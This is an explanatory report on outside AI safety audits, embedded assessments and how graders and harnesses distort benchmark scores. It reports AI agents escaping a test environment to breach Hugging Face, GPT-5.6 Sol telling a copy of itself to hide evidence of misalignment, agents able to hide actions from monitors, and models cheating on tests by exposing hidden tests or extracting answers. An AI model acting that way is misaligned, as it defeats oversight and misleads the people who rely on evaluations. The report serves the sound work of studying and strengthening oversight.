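Many safety claims have little to do with how a model performs in a test, so a panel's grades and published transcripts do little to verify them. A developer may claim that training never rewarded its model for deceiving people, that staff would notice if the model misbehaved while doing the company's own work, or that nobody could steal the weights. The evidence for such claims is in the company's code and logs and in what its employees know. Supporters of confidential access want outside experts to examine that evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish their conclusions.

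*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the most ambitious proposal. Third parties with deep but secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also assess the company as a whole, because a model can do harm even if it is never released. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems, and the proposal would extend that practice to AI safety.

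Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. These organizations carry out this kind of assessment and would gain if it became standard. But events in 2026 supported the proposal's point about harm from inside a company. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of OpenAI's released products would not have examined how the company contained its own experiments. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, and outsiders can't check it without the company's records.

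### Why fewer incidents may not be good news

METR's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a more specific argument for access. OpenAI had monitored the model's internal use extensively and told METR about the incidents it found, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions). METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. It believes a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out.

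Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that OpenAI's monitors report 40 incidents in one quarter and 10 in the next. The number of reports r depends on the number of real incidents i and the share d that the monitors catch:

r = i × d.

Suppose the number of incidents the monitors report falls from 40 to 10. If the monitors catch 80% throughout, real incidents have fallen from 50 to 12 or 13. But if the model still misbehaves 50 times and has become better at hiding it, so that the monitors now catch only 20%, they will also report 10. An outsider who sees only the reports can't distinguish the two cases.

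An assessor with access to the monitoring system can estimate d, the share of incidents the system catches, by planting incidents and counting how many it detects. If it detects 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. That estimate may be too high, because incidents caused by a model that has learned what the system misses will be harder to catch than planted ones. Assessors therefore also want to see training records, which may show whether the model was rewarded for behaviour that escaped notice.

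Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes a related case for looking inside the model itself. Apollo accepts that black-box tests have been useful as a first assessment before release, but wants deeper access to evaluate behaviour, such as deception, that could lead to a loss of control.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different evidence behind it. One auditor may have read the company's description of its safeguards, while another inspected the code and interviewed the engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

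- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
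- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted as they examine the company's systems, procedures and risks. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is also not yet feasible.

The levels describe how strong the evidence is, so a company could pass an AAL-1 audit with excellent safeguards or fail an AAL-2 audit with poor ones. By their definitions, even an AAL-2 auditor could miss a deliberate deception. For example, a company could leave a training run out of the records it hands over, and an auditor working from those records would have no obvious way to notice.

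For the higher levels, auditors would need evidence including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises. A language model could also summarise documents the company will not share directly, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

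### When access helps and when more data will do

Granting access burdens a company, so it matters how much auditors gain from it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of three resources. Access meant how much of the model the auditor could see, from its final answer to its hidden layers, the stages of computation between question and answer. Data meant the number of queries the auditor could send. Compute meant the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that learned from examples to reach the right verdict.

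The researchers trained probes with many combinations of these resources and measured how well each performed. Combinations that perform equally well form a level curve, which shows how much of one resource can replace another. The results differed across three tasks:

- Measuring unfairness. The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models with known gaps. More data and compute helped more than access did.
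- Detecting manipulation. The probe judged whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most.
- Detecting lies. The probe separated lies from honest answers by four large language models. Access to a first hidden layer was crucial, while extra data and compute helped modestly. On kinds of lie that the probe had not met in training, more access did not always help, but more compute did.

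Sampling error helps explain the result for unfairness. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, an auditor who runs 50 queries per group would measure that 10-point gap with a margin of error of about 19 points. The auditor can cut the margin to about 4 points by running 1,000 queries per group, without seeing inside the model.

A company that refuses access to a model's internals could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. This would work badly for an auditor who suspects the company of manipulating the evidence, and the upper assurance levels exist to deal with that suspicion.

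The study bears only indirectly on access to a company. Goyal and colleagues used small models for two of the three tasks, and always knew the right answers. They did not vary access to staff, documents or training logs, though they suggest that others could extend the method to documents and logs. They cite an earlier, more relevant experiment in which two teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not.

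### From single models to whole companies

METR's agreements with developers show how outside access grew. In 2025, it evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement, mainly to find out what the model could do. METR thought it very unlikely that incremental development beyond GPT-5 would produce the abilities it was worried about, unless progress departed sharply from the trend. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it updated the forecast to cover another six months. It did not assess that model's alignment or the risk of misuse.

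This kind of evaluation covers one model around the time of its release. METR (2025) planned to assess each company periodically for the risk of losing control of its AI, and then combine the assessments into a report on the industry. One reason to prefer periodic assessments is that a company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, or never release it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. METR got far more information than it needed to test one model, but each company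 could keep its own confidential evidence from readers.

METR has since looked more closely at a single company, publishing a report on 5 November 2026 about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. The report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. Outside assessors can evidently publish uncomfortable findings about a company that gives them access.

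### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigate on its premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave them two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The inquiry therefore had at most 18 person-days on site.

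Goyal and colleagues list further limits: the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report. Without that access to the model, the investigators could study records of the agents' actions but could not rerun the situation with small changes to see what had caused the behaviour.

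The three researchers also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. CAISI had dealt with such problems in its own reviewers by refining their instructions and having people check the results, but a six-day visit leaves little time for that.

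The inquiry still gave the public an account of the breach from someone other than OpenAI, and the researchers were free to describe the weaknesses of their methods. Readers can be more confident in what the researchers found than in the idea that they found everything. The researchers had seven questions and six days, so they could easily have missed a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

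### The monitoring pilot and its two reports

METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI that summer, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, internal documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide many of their actions from the monitors.

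OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad summary became public on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. Some of their earlier evaluations had allowed this, and the evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

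A detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help an attacker and might end up in a model's training data. That is a good reason to keep some of the 61 pages private, but it doesn't justify hiding the redactions. An evaluator can say that the company removed two pages about one component without revealing an exploit, and this tells readers where the summary is incomplete.

### The embedded assessments of 2026

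In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators longer-lasting access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

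Six days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who will watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled. Anthropic was in talks with METR about parts of the work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

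Later that month, OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

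The four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the monitors again. Transluce is to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.

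The table combines the companies' and assessors' announcements with details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Dashes mark terms that these sources don't specify.

| Assessor and company | Duration | Access | Contact with employees | Publication and redaction | Who receives the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
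| Accenture at Anthropic | – | "Comparable to an employee's" | Direct | No reporting standard yet | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Agreed models and periods, including training checkpoints, code, data and reasoning | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – |
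| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Internal models and systems, including training runs | – | Goodfire will publish some findings | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Checkpoints, test and training records, and monitoring records from one run | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning, past transcripts and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Public report on released models only; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

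If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo will also test four specific claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Because each claim could turn out to be false, the assessment is more informative than a general review of safety practices. But it covers only selected models, so it falls short of AAL-2, which examines the whole company.

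Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an outside check. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but compares it to contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it will do less to help the public judge whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

There is little evidence about results yet. Transluce hopes to follow its December pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, while Apollo did not announce a start date.

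### Employee-like access, as promised and as agreed

Critics say that OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

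The rules about employees have drawn the most criticism. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work.

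Apollo cannot publish a claim just because an employee made it in an approved conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that the company refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some evidence was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

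The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may be describing a plan the company dropped. A formal statement also gives readers something to hold OpenAI to. The restriction on who may talk is harder to justify on those grounds, since Apollo would have to confirm an unapproved employee's account too. An employee who wants to report a problem may also stay silent if the company will learn about the conversation first.

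OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He thinks the assessors are credible and the investigations valuable, and he points out that nobody forced OpenAI to go this far. But he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

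The critics are right about the promise. An employee does not normally need the company's permission before talking to a colleague, and OpenAI has not claimed that its assessors have the same freedom. Still, the agreements improve on earlier practice in one respect. Apollo and Transluce are allowed to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, which the evaluators in the summer's monitoring pilot could not do independently.

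Anthropic's promise sounds stronger but is harder to assess. Anthropic offers evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but its announcement does not settle what they may report. Transluce's terms are narrower, but they are public and specific, so outsiders will be able to tell whether OpenAI kept to them. Anthropic's evaluators could end up with more or less freedom than OpenAI's, depending on details that Anthropic had not yet worked out in September.

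### The companies' fear of leaks

Companies have a real reason to restrict assessors. Reuters reported in October that they worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. The risk is greater when the same organisation works for several developers. METR has received confidential information from four companies, and Accenture expects to work with other AI developers besides Anthropic. An assessor who learns how one company solved a training problem will still know it when visiting another, even if they don't intend to pass it on.

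Deeper access can also expose more than an assessment needs. A company's internal messages may contain personal information, legal advice and product plans unrelated to safety. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access can help people reconstruct features of a model, extract its training data or train a copy from its answers. Access to source code and training records would reveal much more.

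OpenAI can already reduce this risk by screening Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, providing the computers they use and keeping them on site. Cooling-off periods can limit how soon assessors move to a rival. These measures protect the code however many employees an assessor talks to, so the fear of leaks explains the locked-down computers better than it explains the approved list of employees.

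The company could also offer narrower access to its messages. An assessor investigating a disabled monitor might search only the channels the monitoring team used that month, with personal messages removed. A third party could check that the search included every relevant channel. OpenAI would still face some risk of a leak, but the assessor could learn what staff had said before they knew outsiders would ask.

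But a company that screens assessors can keep out its harshest critics, just as it can when it gates access to transcripts. Transluce can take disputes over access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which it describes as independent. This appeal process is better than none, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests during the pilot.

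### Conclusions that readers can't check

A deeper objection from people who favour open records is that an embedded assessor may see the most relevant evidence and still have to ask readers to believe a conclusion without it. Better contracts would only partly address this. If two assessors disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its monitors, outsiders can't tell who is right without the transcripts. Apollo's agreement explicitly allows OpenAI to request the redaction of confidential evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions.

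*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public information alone can't justify trust either, because companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret and interpreting the evidence takes expertise. It proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Transluce's agreement follows part of this plan by sending its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. That committee belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so this offers little reassurance to readers who distrust OpenAI's governance.

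The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a problem because such models may be more capable than anything on sale and may have wide access to a company's own systems. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but fail on an internal one, the public will learn only about the success on released models, while the committee will also learn about the failure. Transluce can disclose the ban, so careful readers will know not to extend its conclusions to internal models.

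An accurate finding can go out of date before anyone outside the company reads it. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while the company was expanding it. When they published their summary three months later, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

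## How graders and test set-ups change the score

Embedded assessors, customers and regulators all use test scores, which can change by tens of points depending on what grades the work and which harness the model runs in. Supporters of open records want readers to be able to inspect the grader and the harness, while their opponents would leave that to a competent evaluator. Most evidence so far concerns how often graders and harnesses produce misleading scores, and who noticed.

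### Three kinds of grader

A program is the cheapest grader and applies the same rules to every model. But it can check only what its author thought to include, so it may reject a correct answer the author did not foresee or accept a wrong one that passes the checks.

A person with a rubric can recognise an unexpected solution, but the rubric still determines what counts and how the points add up. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned the reference solutions to 238 business-school cases into checklists. The same Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers scored 88.4% when each point on a checklist earned partial credit, and 49.6% when an answer had to meet every point. If an answer has an independent 88% chance of meeting each of six points, it has only a 46% chance (0.88⁶) of meeting all six. The stricter score is more relevant to a client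 who needs a complete analysis.

An LLM judge can grade an answer much as a person would, and it costs little more to run than a program. Patel and colleagues used one to apply their checklists, and checked its grading by having three people independently grade a subset of the answers. The typical failure of an LLM judge is bias, which does not average out when more questions are added.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

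SWE-bench Verified was supposed to have reliable tests. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's later review of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

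At least 59.4% of the 138 problems were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. In one task, a repair passes only if it contains a function named "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the fault without it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, the developers of a mathematics package fixed three faults together, and the model receives a description of only one but has to pass the tests for all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

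OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 benchmark problems it examined, or 59.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives that figure as the share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because a model kept failing them, so flawed problems were bound to be common. The 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The other 362 may also have faults, particularly tests that accept incomplete repairs. A model passes those easily, so OpenAI's selection would have missed them.

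A model that solved everything except the 82 flawed problems would score about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to distinguish better models. A model that had seen the original fixes in training could score higher, because it could reproduce the function names that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to an option that the task did not mention and that the developers had added in a later version of the software.

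The Decoder points out that OpenAI may gain from retiring a test on which contamination inflates its rivals' scores. But OpenAI published worked examples, and the tasks are public, so a rival that disagrees can examine the same code.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken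 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests too narrow. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but compatible with it, because OpenAI also counted tests that are too easy to pass. The engineers named insufficient testing as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

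By the engineers' count, that leaves about 25% of the tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model working only from the description should usually fail these tasks. The top model scored 80.3%, which is more than the remaining 75%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirement from nearby code or known the original solution. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

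### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

A patch (a proposed code change) can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers, the people who look after it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The automated tests had passed 265 of the patches.

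Maintainers differ in their standards, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points before it.

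Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported fault, mistakes that a good test would catch. METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, so better prompting or a round of feedback might close much of the gap. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the grading more lenient.

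A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two other projects. The model passed the tests on 38% of attempts, but METR's staff examined 15 of its patches and found none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these needed an estimated 26 minutes more work on average. The reviewers were not blinded and counted missing documentation as a failure, so the later study is better evidence.

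The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks o3 struggled with have tests that reject correct repairs, because a patch that fails a flawed test may also be wrong, and maintainers ask for more than a working repair. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks with an acceptable patch runs up to 19%.

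### LLM judges compared with experts

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval picks the same winner as a human expert 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Five points sounds like a small loss. If each expert picks the better piece of work with probability 0.82, as the 71% implies under simple assumptions, then a grader that makes independent errors picks it with probability q, where

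0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.66.

This gives q = 0.75, so the grader would get one comparison in four wrong, while the expert would get fewer than one in five wrong.

The direction of a grader's errors matters more than their number. Errors in both directions pull a result towards 50%, as the experts' own errors do. A grader with the same overall accuracy whose errors all favour one model could add as much as 25 points to that model's win rate. An agreement rate can't distinguish the two cases. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts for grading GDPval, and do not provide automated results for all of the 220 published tasks.

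In a June 2026 clinical comparison, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same pairs of unlabelled answers that physicians had graded. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians had ranked it last on every measure.

Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each judge's ranking of the four systems matched the physicians' ranking. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. With no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2.

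| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| Three models as a jury | −0.067 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

Random guessing would get half of the pairs right. Combining the model judges into a jury did not help, though people often recommend this to correct a single judge's bias. The judges' results also showed larger differences between the systems than the physicians' did, so they looked more decisive than they should have.

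The physicians' ratings are an imperfect standard. They rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so a judge that ranked those two in the opposite order would score lower on agreement because of a difference that may not exist. The physicians may also have undervalued GPT-5.5's short answers, in which case part of its apparent preference for its own answers is a difference in taste. Feng and colleagues used the models as judges without tuning them, and think LLM judges need substantial tuning and validation before anyone relies on them.

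### Correcting a score for grader error

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can correct for it. Let t be the share of a model's answers that are really correct. The grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then made up of st correct ones and f(1 − t) wrong ones, so

observed score = st + f(1 − t).

Rearranging gives the true rate:

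t = (observed score − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a model scores 70% and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers. If the grader also accepts 20% of wrong answers, the model's true score is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 66.7%. If it accepts 40% of them, the true score is (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 54.5%. Overly strict tests reject more correct answers and make a model look worse than it is, while incomplete tests accept more wrong answers and make it look better. On a benchmark with both faults, such as SWE-bench Pro, the errors may partly cancel out, but evaluators can't assume that they do.

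METR's study suggests an f close to 40% when the standard is acceptance by a maintainer. Five models attempted 95 tasks each, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. Subtracting the adjusted gap of 24 points leaves about 32% that maintainers would accept. The other 68% fell short but include the 24% that passed the tests, so f is about 24/68, or 35%. It would be lower if a patch only had to work, because some of the patches that passed the tests but fell short worked and were just badly written.

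The evaluator has to measure f separately for each model, because f depends on what a model's wrong answers look like. One model may write code that crashes, which any test will catch, while another may write plausible code that handles only the common cases, or may exploit the test itself. If f is 20% for the first model and 40% for the second, both can score 70% while their true rates differ by 12 points. Applying an average f to both models would hide that difference. The value of s can also vary, since a model that remembers the original repair will pass strict tests that reject other correct solutions.

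Measuring f takes a lot of expert time. Suppose experts grade a random sample of one model's answers without seeing the program's verdicts. They find 50 wrong answers, 10 of which the program had accepted. The estimate of f is 20%, but the 95% margin is about 11 points either way, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 61% to 71%. That range excludes the sampling error in the original 70%. METR had too few rejected patches to estimate how often the tests rejected acceptable work for each model, so it used one rate for all five.

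### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is the case in which f differs most between models, and in June 2026 it prevented METR from getting a reliable measurement. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

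GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

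| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as instructed. It may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without one available. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it did not use, although finding a hidden answer also takes some skill. Leaving the runs out biases the score if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, because the remaining runs are then the easier ones. It also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper limit exceeds five years of full-time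 work.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It therefore had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer, to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

An earlier model had the same problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successful runs and disqualified those that had exploited a shortcut. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from the test.

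### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Even with a perfect grader, scores would still depend on the harness, because it affects what the model does. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for two harnesses that differ in what the model can remember.

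In the Standard harness, only the visible notes the model chooses to write carry forward from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and when the conversation gets long, it replaces earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

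| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

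Astra scored higher with its memory preserved and no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Standard scores also dip oddly at low effort. This may be because, with reasoning switched off, the model puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

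OpenAI argues that its customers use models with these settings, so a test without them doesn't measure the product people buy. ARC Prize values the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons consistent. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with that interface, but it will report results from both harnesses. Both positions are sound because the harnesses serve different purposes. The 99.9% score is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. Comparing Astra with a rival requires results for both models from the same harness.

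TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's models are not the only ones that benefit from a different harness. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but it clears every level in a harness Nvidia has since built.

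### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, asks evaluators to say which kind of claim they are testing, because each needs a different set-up:

- To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably assemble.
- To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness for all of them or a standard set chosen in advance.
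- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could carry out, including any custom harness.

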